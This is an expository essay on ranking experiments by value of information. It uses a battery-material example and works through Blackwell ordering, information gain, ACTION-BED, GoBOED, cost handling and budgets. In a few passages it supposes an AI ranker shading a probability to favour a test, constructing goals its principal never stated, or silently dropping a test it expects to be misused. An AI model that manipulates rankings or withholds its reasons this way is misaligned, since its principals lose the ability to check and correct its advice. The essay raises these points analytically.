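# Human-specified costs, constraints and decisions in AI rankings of experiments by value of information

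## What a value-of-information ranking needs and who could supply it

The value of information is the gain that a decision-maker can expect from choosing after seeing a result instead of before it. Decision analysts use it to rank experiments. For each experiment, they work out how the possible results would change the decision and how much better off the decision-maker would be on average, then subtract the experiment's cost. "Experiment" here means any costly way of getting an observation, from a laboratory test to a clinical trial.

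An experiment has value in this sense only to someone who has a choice to make and cares how it turns out. That person or body is the principal, and the system that scores and orders the experiments is the ranker. When the ranker is an AI, people might write down the principal's aims and options and leave the AI to do the arithmetic. Or they might be unable to write down enough, so that the AI has to work out some of the aims or make some up. It is an open question which of these is closer to the truth, and the answer may well differ from one part of the calculation to another.

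Whether ranking experiments well requires having goals matters most to people who want AI to help with science without pursuing any. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system of this kind, called Scientist AI, that would suggest informative experiments for humans to carry out. If good rankings do require goals, such a tool is harder to build than it looks.

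### The formula and where it came from

Suppose the principal must choose one action, $a$, from a list. How well the action turns out depends on the state of the world, $\theta$, which the principal does not know. The prior is the set of probabilities that the principal assigns to the possible states before any experiment. The utility $u(a,\theta)$ measures how good action $a$ is in state $\theta$. An experiment yields an observation, $y$, and valuing the experiment also requires knowing how likely each observation is in each state, such as how often a test misses a real fault. Bayes' theorem then turns the prior into a revised set of probabilities for each possible $y$.

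Without the experiment, the principal does best to take the action with the highest average utility under the prior. With it, the principal sees $y$ first and takes whichever action is best in the light of it. The difference between the two averages is the expected value of sample information:

$$E_y\big[\max_a E(u(a,\theta)\mid y)\big] - \max_a E(u(a,\theta))$$

On the left the maximum sits inside the average over $y$, because the principal may choose a different action for each result. On the right there is one choice for all cases. If the experiment would reveal the state exactly, the same subtraction gives the expected value of perfect information:

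$$E_\theta\big[\max_a u(a,\theta)\big] - \max_a E(u(a,\theta))$$

Both quantities appear under these names in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (Raiffa and Schlaifer, 1961). Raiffa and Schlaifer's method works backwards from the last choice. It finds the best action after each possible result, averages over the results, and then compares the experiments. Subtracting an experiment's cost leaves its net value, which they call the expected net gain of sampling. The subtraction makes sense only if cost and benefit are in the same unit.

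Five years later Ronald Howard, an engineering professor at Stanford, described perfect information as the services of a clairvoyant, in a paper that Howard and Matheson (1984) reprinted in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*. The most you would pay a clairvoyant to tell you the unknown quantity is a ceiling on what any real experiment on that quantity can be worth. Howard compared this ceiling to the ideal engine against which engineers judge real ones. A ranker can use it to strike out any experiment that costs more than perfect information would be worth, without modelling how accurate the experiment is.

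A result that could not change the principal's choice is worth nothing, however surprising it is. The converse is a basic theorem in the lecture notes *Sequential Decisions*. If a free experiment might change the decision, it is strictly better to run the experiment before deciding.

### Two tests of a battery material

A firm is deciding whether to build batteries with a new material. It believes that the material is durable with probability 0.5 and, independently, toxic with probability 0.1. In millions of dollars, building pays 20 if the material is safe and durable, −8 if it is safe but not durable, and −L if it is toxic, whether or not it is durable. L is the total cost the firm assigns to the toxic outcome, including recalls, lawsuits and people made ill, and is set to 100 here. Not building pays 0.

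With no test, building has an expected payoff of 0.45 × 20 − 0.45 × 8 − 0.1 × 100 = −4.6, so the firm stays out and gets 0.

Suppose the firm could run a perfect durability test before deciding. If the material proves durable, building is worth 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 100 = 8, so the firm builds. If it does not, building is worth −17.2, so the firm stays out and gets 0. Each result has probability 0.5, so the firm's expected value with the test is 0.5 × 8 = 4.0. Without the test it would be 0, so the test is worth 4.0.

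With a perfect toxicity test, the firm builds only if the result is safe, which has probability 0.9. Building is then worth 0.5 × 20 − 0.5 × 8 = 6 million, so the firm can expect 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 million. With both tests, it builds only if the material is durable and safe, which has probability 0.45, and can expect 0.45 × 20 = 9 million. This is also the expected value of perfect information, since nothing else affects the payoffs. On these numbers, the firm should turn down any research programme on the material that costs more than 9 million, however good the science.

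So the toxicity test comes first, as long as it costs at most 1.4 million more than the durability test. Ranking by information gain, the expected reduction in uncertainty in bits, reverses this order. The durability test yields 1 bit because its two outcomes are equally likely, while the toxicity test yields only 0.47 bits because the firm was already 90% sure of the answer.

Howard objected to bits as a general measure of importance on these grounds. If losing everything in the stock market and having whale steak for supper are equally probable, news of either carries the same amount of information in the technical sense. In Howard's example, a company bids for a contract. Its cost could be anything from 0 to 1 and its rivals' lowest bid anything from 0 to 2, with every value in each range equally likely. The company's best bid is 5/4, for an expected profit of 27/96. Learning its own cost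 beforehand would add 1/96. Learning the rivals' lowest bid would add 27/96, though its range of uncertainty is only twice as wide. The rivals' bid is worth more because knowing it lets the company decide whether to win the contract, which knowing its own cost does not.

Real tests are sometimes wrong, and the formula can account for this. Suppose a cheap screen catches 80 per cent of toxic materials and wrongly flags 10 per cent of safe ones. After a clean result, the chance of toxicity falls from 10 per cent to 2.4 per cent and the firm builds; after a flag, it stays out. The value of the screen is 0.81 × 6 − 0.02 × 100 = 2.86, where 0.81 is the chance that the material is safe and gets a clean result, and 0.02 is the chance that it is toxic and gets a clean result. Now suppose the screen catches only half of the toxic materials. A clean result then lowers the chance of toxicity to 5.8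 per cent, but building pays only if that chance is below about 5.7 per cent. The firm would stay out whatever the result, so the screen would be worth nothing to it, even though the result is informative about the material.

The value of a set of experiments is not simply the sum of their separate values. The two perfect tests are worth 4.0 and 5.4 alone but 9.0 together, less than their sum of 9.4. In Howard's bidding problem, the two facts are worth 29/96 together, more than the 28/96 sum of their separate values. Scores for single experiments are therefore a poor guide to choosing a set of them.

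### The inputs and their possible sources

Raiffa and Schlaifer start by assuming that "the decision maker can specify" six things: the actions, the states, the experiments, their possible results, the utilities and the probabilities. For a ranking by an AI, it helps to list costs separately from the rest of the utility, because different people tend to know each. Two further inputs, constraints and lookahead, affect what the ranker recommends. A constraint rules out an experiment however valuable it is. Lookahead is the number of future experiments the ranker considers when it scores the next one.

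| Input | In the battery case | Who could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate experiments | A durability test, a toxicity test, a cheap screen | The firm's engineers, or an AI that searches a larger set |
| Beliefs | 0.5 for durable, 0.1 for toxic, and the error rates of each test | Past records, experts, or the AI's own predictions |
| Actions | Build or stay out | The firm, perhaps with suggestions from the AI |
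| Utility | 20, −8, −L and 0 | The firm, or an AI that estimates it from the firm's record |
| Costs | The price of each test and of the delay | Laboratories and accountants, with an AI forecasting the delay |
| Constraints | No tests on animals, for instance | The firm, its regulators, an ethics committee |
| Lookahead | Score one test alone, or allow for a second one afterwards | Whoever sets up the ranker, or the ranker itself |

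A principal who adopts an AI's probabilities lets it influence the ranking, even though beliefs seem the safest input to delegate. The material is either toxic or not, and an AI that has read the toxicology literature may well estimate the probability better than the firm's managers. Raiffa and Schlaifer point out that where there is a long enough record, any two reasonable people would assign nearly the same probabilities. But their theory concerns the decision-maker's own probabilities, and a small change in these can alter the ranking. If the chance of toxicity is 0.05 instead of 0.1, the durability test is worth 6.3 and the toxicity test 5.0, which reverses their order without any change in anyone's values. A small enough L would also reverse it. A ranker biased toward one of the tests could therefore put it first by shading a single probability.

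An AI is also well suited to listing the experiments. An experiment that nobody has thought of cannot be ranked first, and there are far too many possible experiments to write out. Bengio and colleagues would train a generator that is more likely to propose an experiment the more information it is expected to provide. Adding experiments need not change what the principal wants. Adding actions is more delicate. If the AI adds "build, but seal the toxic part in a steel case", it changes which results are worth having and assumes that the firm would be willing to do this and could say what it would be worth.

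Raiffa and Schlaifer did not think that formal methods could supply the list of actions. They held that the analysis of any decision has to begin with the decision-maker choosing, by intuition, which courses of action deserve further thought, and that the search for the best of all possible courses is hopeless. The formula finds the best item on a list that someone has already shortened. Whoever shortens the list has done part of the ranking, which counts against the idea that people could state everything and leave the AI to calculate. The need for a shortlist counts just as much against the idea that an AI could do without people, because the AI would need some way to tell which actions belong on it.

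Utility is the input that people find hardest to supply. In the standard procedure, an experimenter chooses a utility function, assesses the probabilities and takes the design with the highest expected utility. *Expected Information as Expected Utility* (1979) raises the difficulty that a working scientist typically lacks the clear ideas this requires and cannot reasonably be expected to have them. The firm can price a battery that wears out, but it may have no idea what L is. A physicist measuring a constant may not know of any action that depends on the answer.

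Ranking experiments by information gain only partly avoids this problem, even though it takes only beliefs and a model of the experiment. *ACTION-BED* (Rossa, Phillips and Rainforth, 2026) proves that, under fairly mild conditions, ranking designs by how much they reduce uncertainty is equivalent to ranking them by how well some later action will go. The measure of uncertainty determines both the action and the loss (a loss is a utility with the sign reversed). If uncertainty is measured in bits, the action is to announce a probability for every possible state, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true state. That loss is sensible if the aim is a good general picture of the world, but the battery firm cares about something else, and someone still has to decide whether it is the right loss for the case in hand.

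### Computing, inferring and constructing a goal

An AI can be involved with a principal's aims in three different ways, and much of the disagreement about whether a ranker needs goals comes from confusing them.

The ranker may compute with a goal that someone has given it. The firm writes L = 100 and the ranker returns 5.4 for toxicity and 4.0 for durability. The formula's maximisation over actions works out what the firm would do after each result, given the firm's own payoffs. The ranker doesn't need to want anything to do this, and even a clerk who opposed the firm's goals could do the same calculation. The calculation can also be complex without the ranker supplying its own goal. The method of Rossa and colleagues trains one neural network to choose experiments and another to choose the action that follows, both at once, by simulating many possible outcomes. In their tests, it often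 gathered more information, even measured in bits, than earlier methods built to gather information. The user still supplies the loss and the model of the world used in the simulations.

The AI may instead infer the goal from evidence about what the principal wants. Say the firm has left L blank, but its records show that it once paid 3 million to remove a 5 per cent chance of a toxic recall. If the two cases are alike, the firm must have put the harm at 60 million or more, since 5 per cent of 60 million is 3 million. The ranker can use that as a rough estimate of L. The estimate may be wrong, perhaps because an insurer insisted on the payment, and in that case the firm can say so. The ranker is estimating somebody's goal much as it estimates the chance of toxicity, and both estimates are open to the same kinds of error.

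Goal construction goes further, because the AI supplies an objective that the principal has not stated and does not already hold. Suppose the people most at risk from the material are those who will dismantle the worn-out batteries in another country, and nobody at the firm has ever considered them. If the ranker adds 40 million to L on their account, that figure doesn't correspond to any fact about the firm. The addition could improve on the firm's values, but it still comes from the ranker, and it will move some experiments up the list and others down.

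In practice, inferring is hard to distinguish from constructing, because people often have no settled view until someone asks them. A manager who has never considered L may name a figure when questioned, and might have named a different one if the question had been different. A reasonable test is that the ranker was inferring the number if the principal's record or considered judgement could show it to be mistaken, and constructing it if nothing about the principal could. Whether a default setting counts as constructed depends on why it is used. A scientist who picks information gain because they want a better general picture has given the ranker a goal to compute with. A ranker that falls back on information gain because nobody filled in the utility has constructed one, if only a modest one. The battery firm would then find its durability test at the top of the list without ever having said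 that it cared more about durability.

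## Stating the decision that the results will inform

An AI can rank some experiments without being told what decision they will inform. Ignoring price, the perfect toxicity test is at least as good as the cheap screen for any firm with any payoffs, because a firm that has the perfect result can imitate the screen. Flagging toxic material with probability 0.8 and safe material with probability 0.1 reproduces the screen's error rates, so the firm can use the perfect test to do anything it could do with the screen.

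### Comparisons that hold for every decision

Statisticians call the imitation a garbling of the original, meaning the same result with noise added. Experiment $B$, with results $z$, is a garbling of experiment $A$, with results $y$, if there are fixed probabilities $M(z\mid y)$ such that, for every state $\theta$,

$$P_B(z\mid\theta)=\sum_y M(z\mid y)\,P_A(y\mid\theta)$$

The noise $M$ may depend on the result $y$ but not on the state, since whoever adds it has seen only the result.

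By a theorem that grew out of David Blackwell's *Comparison of Experiments* (1951), $A$ is worth at least as much as $B$ to every decision-maker, whatever their actions, utilities and prior, if and only if $B$ is a garbling of $A$. The imitation argument proves the "if" direction. The converse is more surprising, because it means that if $B$ is not a garbling of $A$, then $B$ is worth more than $A$ for some decision. *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) gave a new proof that also covers experiments with infinitely many possible outcomes.

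*Coarse-graining and the Blackwell order* (2017) points out that one can choose between pairs of this kind without knowing the utility or even the probabilities of the states. A ranker could safely use the theorem to remove dominated experiments from its list. For example, a screen that catches 80 per cent of toxic materials dominates one that catches 50 per cent if both wrongly flag 10 per cent of safe ones. One can imitate the weaker screen by randomly keeping about 61 per cent of the better screen's flags and turning about 4 per cent of its clean results into flags.

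Most pairs of experiments are not like this, even when both address the same question. Suppose a strict screen catches every toxic material but also flags 30 per cent of safe ones. With L at 100, the firm builds only after a clean result, so the strict screen is worth 0.63 × 6 = 3.78, against 2.86 for the screen that catches 80 per cent. With L at 10, the strict screen is worth nothing, because so many of its flags are false that the firm would build even after a flag. The other screen is still worth 0.26. This reversal proves that adding noise to either screen cannot produce the other. *Lower Bounds for Prior Independent Algorithms* (2021) notes that if one utility strictly favours the first experiment and another strictly favours the second, neither experiment can be a garbling of the other.

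The durability and toxicity tests have even less in common because they concern independent facts, and no processing of a durability result provides information about toxicity. Most pairs of experiments on a laboratory's list of proposals are like this, so Blackwell's theorem leaves most of the list unordered.

A principal can get more pairs of experiments ranked by giving just the general form of the decision, without any numbers. In some decisions, states and actions both run from low to high, and higher actions pay off better in higher states. An example is choosing how high to build a flood wall when the size of the next flood is uncertain. For these decisions, statisticians use the Lehmann order, which ranks one experiment above another if it is at least as useful in every decision of this form. *On the Monotonicity of Information Measures* (2024) explains that it ranks more pairs than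 Blackwell's order because the comparison has to hold for fewer decisions. The Lehmann order applies only to experiments in which higher results point to higher states.

### How payoffs and actions reorder the tests

Suppose the firm learns that the toxic ingredient causes only a mild rash, and lowers L from 100 to 10. Building without a test is now worth 5.4 − 0.1 × 10 = 4.4, so the firm builds by default. With the durability test, it builds only after a pass, for an expected 0.5 × (18 − 1) = 8.5, so the test is worth 4.1. With the toxicity test, it still expects 5.4, which makes that test worth only 1.0, so the durability test moves from second place to first.

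| L (millions) | Choice without a test | Durability test | Toxicity test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Build | 4.1 | 1.0 |
| 54 | Indifferent | 6.3 | 5.4 |
| 72 | Stay out | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| 100 | Stay out | 4.0 | 5.4 |
| 200 | Stay out | 0 | 5.4 |

The ranking of the two tests by value reverses at L = 72. Information gain stays at 1 bit for durability and 0.47 bits for toxicity in every row, because it does not depend on L. At L = 200 the durability test is worth nothing despite its higher information gain, because the risk of toxicity would stop the firm from going ahead even if the material proved durable.

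The table also shows that the firm doesn't need to name L, only to judge whether it is above or below 72, which is much easier for a board. But a rough estimate may not be enough to decide this. If the firm can say only that L is at least 60, based on what it once paid to avoid a toxic recall, both orders remain possible.

Changing the list of actions can change the ranking of the tests even if every payoff stays the same. If L stays at 100, the firm might also consider sealing the toxic part in a steel case, which adds 5 million to the cost and prevents all the harm. A sealed battery pays 15 if the material is durable and −13 if it is not, so without any test the firm would now build sealed batteries and expect a payoff of 1.0. The durability test raises this to 7.5, so it is worth 6.5. The toxicity test raises it to 5.5, because the firm would leave out the case if the material proved safe,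 so it is worth 4.5. The durability test therefore ranks first again.

*Search as Computation Allocation* (2026) proves that ranking experiments by information gain can favor a much less valuable experiment, even when the information is about the best decision instead of about the world. In its example the decider must guess two independent facts. The first is a coin toss. The second is true with a probability $q$ below one half, and a wrong guess about it loses $1/\epsilon$ times as much. The best decision consists of the two right answers, so learning the coin toss gives 1 bit about the best decision and learning the second fact gives less. Yet learning the coin toss has only $\epsilon/(2q)$ times the value of learning the second fact. With $q$ = 0.1 and $\epsilon$ = 0.01, ranking by information gain picks an experiment worth a twentieth of the alternative, and the ratio approaches zero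 as $\epsilon$ shrinks. Information gain depends on how likely the decider is to be wrong but not on how much each mistake matters, so someone has to specify the losses.

### Choosing experiments for a stated loss

ACTION-BED, the method of Rossa and colleagues, starts from the loss. It scores a plan for a series of experiments by its expected future loss:

$$\mathrm{EFL}(\pi_d)=E_h\big[\min_a E(\ell(a,\theta)\mid h)\big]$$

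The design policy $\pi_d$ is a rule that picks each experiment based on earlier results, $h$ is the complete record of experiments and results, and $\ell$ is the loss from the final action. Apart from the sign, this is the first half of the formula for the expected value of sample information. The second half is the same for every plan, so leaving it out doesn't affect the ranking.

The minimum inside the average makes this expensive to compute. For every record that might arise, the computer has to revise the probabilities and then search for the best action. Rossa and colleagues avoid the inner search by choosing a rule for acting instead of a separate action for each record. An action policy, $\pi_a$, fixes in advance what to do after any record, and the score becomes

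$$\mathrm{EFL}(\pi_d)=\min_{\pi_a} E\big[\ell(\pi_a(h),\theta)\big]$$

In the battery case with L at 100, the durability test allows four such rules. Always building yields −4.6 on average, never building yields 0, building only after a pass yields 4.0, and building only after a fail yields −8.6. Comparing these rules gives the same best value, 4.0, as working backwards from each result, but without calculating revised probabilities.

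Real problems have far too many rules to list, so the method trains a design network and an action network together. After each batch of simulated experiments, the program adjusts both slightly to reduce the loss. In one task, Rossa and colleagues first trained the action network alone on randomly chosen experiments, then trained both networks for 150,000 steps of 2,000 simulated cases each. Results were mostly worse without the initial training, probably because the design network learns poorly from an action network that hasn't yet been trained to use the data.

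Their equivalence theorem links this score to the reduction of uncertainty through scoring rules. A scoring rule penalises announced probabilities once the truth is known, and it is proper if nobody can lower their expected penalty by announcing something they don't believe. Any loss yields a proper scoring rule: let people announce probabilities, take the action that would be best if these were right, and score them by the resulting loss. Announcing probabilities they don't believe cannot lower their expected loss. For the battery firm, announcing a 3 per cent or a 4 per cent chance of toxicity gives the same score, since it builds in both cases, while 5 and 6 per cent lie on opposite sides of the break-even point and score differently. Conversely, a plan that minimises the remaining uncertainty under some proper scoring rule is optimal for a whole family of losses.

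The experiments show the same dependence in larger problems. In one task, two hidden sources emit a signal, the design policy takes 30 sensor readings in sequence, and the action network then estimates where the sources are. Rossa and colleagues trained the system once to minimise squared error and once with a loss that adds the logarithm of the squared error, which keeps rewarding improvement when the error is already tiny. The median squared error was 0.00008 with the logarithm and 0.0027 without it, but in the worst 1 per cent of runs the error was at least 0.96 with the logarithm and 0.058 without it. A principal who can dig again after a miss might well prefer the system trained with the logarithm, while one who might hit a gas main might prefer the other. Part of the difference comes from the readings each system chose. When Rossa and colleagues replaced both action networks with standard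 statistical inference, the readings chosen for the logarithmic loss still led to about three to five times the mean squared error of those chosen for squared error alone.

Optimizing directly for the loss did not always give the best results. In this task, ALINE, a method trained to gather information, had a mean squared error of 0.0021, compared with 0.0055 for the method that optimized for the loss, though ALINE took about two and a half times as much computing. Someone who wants to know where everything is can use almost any information, so choosing experiments by how many bits they yield does little harm.

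In another task, the policy pushes a swinging pendulum over 50 time steps to learn three of its physical properties. The choice of loss mattered more here. The system trained on plain squared error had a squared error of 6.0 thousandths and a weighted error, which stresses some properties over others, of 4.9 thousandths. The system trained on the weighted error had 9.8 and 3.5. Deep Adaptive Design (DAD), an earlier method that maximises information gain, was between the two on both measures, with 7.2 and 4.4. With a double pendulum, DAD appeared to gather slightly more information than the system trained on squared error, but its errors were about twice as large.

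The last task is to recognise a handwritten digit from five small patches of the image. DAD, trained to learn about the whole image, led to 82 per cent accuracy. A variant trained to learn which digit it was led to 95 per cent, and ACTION-BED led to 97 per cent. By the equivalence theorem, the variant and ACTION-BED have the same objective in this task, so the difference between their results comes from how well each can compute it. Most of the improvement over DAD came from specifying that the data would be used to identify the digit.

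In all of these tasks, the researchers specified the loss themselves, and the test cases came from the same model or dataset used in training. The results show how much a stated loss helps a ranker, but they do not show whether a principal could state one.

### A decision with risk limits

A decision-maker often wants the lowest-cost action that keeps some danger within bounds, which is awkward to express as a single loss. *Goal-driven Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Robust Decision-Making Under Model Uncertainty* (Go, Qian and Yoon, 2026) presents GoBOED, a ranker for decisions of this form. After each simulated result, GoBOED updates the probabilities, solves for the lowest-cost action that stays within the limits, and records that action's cost. The best experiment is the one for which this cost is lowest on average. The user can require a limit to hold with a stated probability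 or on average across the worst cases.

In Go and colleagues' first example, a toy problem, a single sensor on a 7 × 7 grid has to help locate a source, and only the source's vertical coordinate matters. Information gain peaks sharply at the centre of the grid, but a broad horizontal band of positions does nearly as well as the best one when judged by the error in the vertical coordinate. They prove more generally that when a limit depends on only some linear combinations of the unknowns, the slope that guides their search for a better design is unaffected by uncertainty about everything else.

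In the epidemic example, health officials can count infections on one of the first 15 days and must then set quarantine rates for people with and without symptoms. They want the lowest economic cost at which the outbreak shrinks with at least 90 per cent probability. Information gain is highest on day 5, but the expected cost of the quarantine is lowest, and roughly constant, when the count is made between about day 7 and day 11. The automatic search returned day 10. In the drug example, a doctor can take one blood sample within 24 hours and then chooses the smallest dose that gives enough exposure while keeping the peak concentration below a toxic threshold with 80 per cent probability. Information gain is highest at hour 17, good sampling times run from about hour 15 to hour 23, and the search returned hour 22.

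The drug case is weak evidence against information gain because its choice falls inside the window, although later samples generally led to somewhat lower doses. The epidemic case is stronger because day 5 falls outside the window. However, the method scores failure in a flawed way. Where no quarantine rate or dose could meet the limit, Go and colleagues filled in the average cost of the cases where one could, which makes the worst situations look ordinary. They leave a better penalty to future work. An official who cared most about those situations might rank the days differently.

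If days 7 to 11 form a flat window, meaning they are nearly equivalent for the decision, the officials can pick a day when the laboratory has staff, and an AI has no reason to recommend one day over the others. Ranking by information gain would have shown the officials a single best day and made every other day look worse.

### Who will act on the result

These calculations assume that someone will take the best action after each result, judged by the principal's own utility. Free information cannot have negative value for such a decider, because they can always ignore it and do what they would have done anyway. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) considers cautious deciders who work with a range of probabilities instead of a single prior. It shows that free information never hurts them if they may disregard it, but can if they have to act on it. The paper adds that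 analysts who set research priorities are always free not to act on inconclusive evidence. That may be true of analysts, but the organisations they advise often have procedures that automatically turn a result into an action.

Suppose L is 200 and the battery firm's procedures send any material that passes the durability test into production. After a pass, building is worth 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 200 = −2. A pass has probability 0.5, so the firm's expected payoff with the test is −1. Without the test, the firm would not build and would get 0, so the test is worth −1 to this firm. It would be worth 0 to an ideal decider, who would not build whatever the result. When L is 100, the same procedure is the best possible response to the test and earns the full 4.0. A firm could easily have adopted it then and failed to revise it when its estimate of the harm went up.

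A difference in values has the same effect as a bad rule. Suppose the principal is a public agency that puts L at 200, but the decision belongs to a firm that puts it at 100. The firm builds after a pass because building is the better choice by its own figures, and the agency again gets −1 from a durability test that costs it nothing. *Axiomatic Foundations of Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) gives an abstract case in which an agent acts on a principal's behalf. The agent chooses a safe action that the principal prefers when it doesn't know the state, but if it learns the state, it can pursue an outcome that it likes and the principal dislikes. The principal would therefore do better to keep the agent uninformed.

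Information can also be worth more to the principal when someone else makes the decision than it could be to an ideal decider. If the agency puts L at 100 and the firm puts it at 10, the firm will build unless something stops it, and the agency's expectation is −4.6. A toxicity test would stop the firm in exactly the cases that matter and raise the agency's expectation to 5.4, a gain of 10.0. Perfect information would be worth only 9.0 to the agency if it made the decision itself. Rejecting every experiment that costs more than the value of perfect information is therefore sound only when the principal makes the decision.

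Decision-makers who share the principal's values can still misread a result. *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (Whitmeyer, 2023) gives the example of a choice between a safe action that pays 0 and a risky one that pays 20 in a good state and −30 in a bad one. The states are equally likely, and the risky action is worth taking only if the chance of the good state is above 60 per cent. Suppose an encouraging test result should raise that chance to 56 per cent. Someone who overreacts and raises it to 62.5 per cent takes the risky action and loses 1.9 on average whenever that result occurs. Because it doesn't always occur, the test is worth about −1.7 to them overall.

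People who underreact to evidence never do worse with some information than with none, but they can do worse with more information than with less. Whitmeyer imagines someone who moves only halfway from the prior to the correct belief. A coarse test with two results, which should put the chance of the good state at 0 or 75 per cent, earns this person 5.0, as much as it would earn anyone. A finer test splits the encouraging result into two, which should put the chance at 62.5 or 87.5 per cent. An ideal decider still earns 5.0, but the underreactor no longer acts on the weaker of these two results and earns 4.6. Because the coarse test is a garbling of the finer one, Blackwell's theorem ranks the finer test at least as high for every ideal decider, whatever their utility, but that ranking can fail for someone who reasons differently. Whitmeyer proves that, among rules that distort correct beliefs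 in some fixed way, Bayes' theorem is the only one under which more information never hurts and sometimes helps.

Asking the decider will not uncover the problem. Whitmeyer notes that deciders always consider some information at least as good as none, because whenever they change their action they believe the change is an improvement. The battery firm would therefore say that durability tests are useful. A ranker that inferred the firm's values from its behavior would also go wrong. Building after every pass makes sense only if L is below 180, so the ranker would conclude that the firm minds toxic batteries less than it actually does.

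Software can have the same trouble with unfamiliar data, so an experimental plan that is excellent for one user of the data may be useless to another. When Rossa and colleagues paired each design policy with action networks trained on data from other design policies, squared errors rose by factors of between 4 and more than 1,000. The networks had learned to rely on which experiments were run as well as on the results, and this misled them when a different policy had chosen the experiments.

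So a ranker needs a description of how people will act on each result, which it can get from them or predict itself. Some decision-makers can write this down, such as a regulator that approves drugs only after a statistically significant trial. For the others, the ranker's prediction is a factual claim rather than a value judgment, and past decisions can show it to be wrong. But relying on predictions gives the ranker an awkward influence over the people it serves. If it expects the firm to misuse the durability result, the ranking that best serves the firm's stated payoffs leaves out the test, and the firm may never learn why. The ranker could avoid this by reporting that the test is worth 0 if the firm responds to the result as well as it can, and −1 if it follows its present procedure. The firm could then skip the test or change the procedure.

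## Stating costs and constraints

So far, the two battery tests have been free. Suppose instead that the durability test costs 3 million and the toxicity test 1 million. The durability test must then be worth 2 million more than the toxicity test to come first, so the point above which the toxicity test comes first falls from L = 72 to L = 32. A firm that knows only that L is at least 60 could not rank the tests when they were free, but it can at these prices. People have to supply the costs too, but knowing them sometimes reduces how precisely people need to estimate harder inputs such as L.

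### Subtracting, dividing and capping

A ranker can subtract each test's cost from its value to get the net value, or divide the value by the cost. These two methods often rank tests differently. A ranker can also leave costs out of the score and apply a budget.

| L (millions) | Net value, durability | Net value, toxicity | Value per unit cost, durability | Value per unit cost, toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
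| 10 | 1.1 | 0 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| 20 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 32 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 1.7 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 4.4 | 1.3 | 5.4 |

At L = 20, the durability test is worth 4.6 and the toxicity test 2.0. Ranking by net value puts the durability test first, but ranking by value per unit cost puts the toxicity test first. The two rankings differ whenever L is between 14.4 and 32.

Subtraction is right if the firm will run only one test and any money it saves is worth its full amount elsewhere. The durability test costs 2 million more and is worth 2.6 million more, so it is the better choice. Division is right, or nearly right, when a fixed budget has to cover many similar projects. If the firm has 30 such materials and 30 million to spend on tests, it can test all of them for toxicity, which is worth 60 million, or ten of them for durability, which is worth 46 million. But division misleads when leftover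 money has no other use. If the firm has one material and 3 million that it can spend only on testing that material, choosing the toxicity test for its higher ratio leaves 2 million unused and loses 2.6 million of value.

The two rules do agree on whether a test is worth running, since its value exceeds its cost exactly when the ratio is above 1. Xie, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-aware Stopping for Bayesian Optimization*, apply this to Bayesian optimization, an automated search for the best setting of something that is expensive to try, such as a chemical recipe or the configuration of a machine-learning model. Their rule ends the search when no remaining trial has an expected improvement greater than its cost. They prove that the rule's expected total of money spent plus remaining shortfall from the best setting is no worse than if the search had stopped after one trial. In their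 experiments, many existing combinations of search method and stopping rule did worse than that, largely because their designers had ignored cost. On 35 model-configuration tasks, the new rule was among the best three of seven rules in 21 to 28 of them, depending on the price of computing time and the search method. On two of three image-recognition tasks, simpler rules did better.

Subtracting cost from expected value, or dividing expected value by cost, can misrank experiments when one trial may make another unnecessary. *The Gittins Index* (2025) treats this kind of search as a version of the Pandora's box problem, in which someone pays to open boxes one at a time and keeps the best prize found. Suppose a chemist needs one catalyst and can test two. Catalyst A works with probability 0.5, would be worth 100, and costs 15 to test. Catalyst B works with probability 0.8, would be worth 60,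 and costs 4 to test. B ranks higher by both subtraction (44 against 35) and division (12 against 3.3). But testing A first earns 57 on average, compared with 55 for testing B first, because a success with A makes the test of B unnecessary, while a success with B still leaves A worth testing.

The correct score for each box is the guaranteed prize at which opening the box would just break even. For A this is 70, because half of (100 − 70) equals the cost of 15, and for B it is 55. When the prizes are independent, opening boxes in order of this score is optimal. The inputs are still prices, payoffs and probabilities that people could write down. The chemist's goals can stay the same, but whoever builds the ranker has to know that the chemist may stop early and will use only one catalyst.

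Subtracting cost from value requires a common unit, and the exchange rate is a judgment about what matters. Someone willing to use 1,000 seconds of computing to raise a model's accuracy by 0.01 values a second at 0.00001 of accuracy. Xie and colleagues insist that the person who poses the problem should set this rate, and that nobody should tune it to make the search perform well. A forecast of the cost itself, by contrast, can eventually be checked against the invoice. Xie and colleagues let the program learn costs as it goes and use their expected value in the score. When costs vary by large factors, the expected cost is well above the typical cost. If the toxicity test has a median cost of 1 million but could easily cost 2.7 times more or less, its expected cost under their model is 1.65 million, and its net value at L = 20 drops from 1.0 to 0.35.

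### Budgets, limits and the prices they imply

Principals often find it easier to name a budget than an exchange rate, but a budget implies an exchange rate. At L = 10, a budget of 2 million rules out the durability test, which has a net value of 1.1 million, and leaves only the toxicity test, which has a net value of 0. The durability test is worth 4.1 million and costs 3 million, so forgoing it makes sense only if each million it would have cost is worth at least 1.37 million elsewhere. If the finance department chose the budget because it matched last year's, nobody has judged whether that is so. A ranker that reports the implied exchange rate lets the firm make that judgment.

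Xie and colleagues give a formula that turns a budget into a price. Let $B$ be the budget, $C$ the cost of the first trial, and $U$ the expected gap between the first setting tried and the best one available. Multiplying every cost by

$$\lambda=\frac{U}{B-C}$$

keeps expected spending within the budget. If the gap is 12, the first trial costs 1 and the budget is 5, the ranker should count each unit of cost as 3. A budget of 13 brings the multiplier down to 1. The formula is cautious and can leave money unspent, so they suggest halving the multiplier each time the search would otherwise stop. It also limits only average spending, and a single search may overrun. A principal who cannot overspend needs a hard cap as well.

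A budget is harder to allocate when each experiment uses a large share of it. *DrugTargetWorld* (2026), a simulated medical database for testing AI scientists, offers its agents two kinds of experiment. Changing a protein in cells costs $150,000 and measures only the immediate effect. Reducing the protein in a living organism costs $400,000 and tracks the effect over five simulated years. An agent with $450,000 can buy three cell experiments or one organism experiment. If the decision depends on a delayed effect, the three cell experiments have no value because they cannot detect it, so an agent cannot choose well by comparing prices alone. The prices are only meant to represent levels of access, but the choice is realistic.

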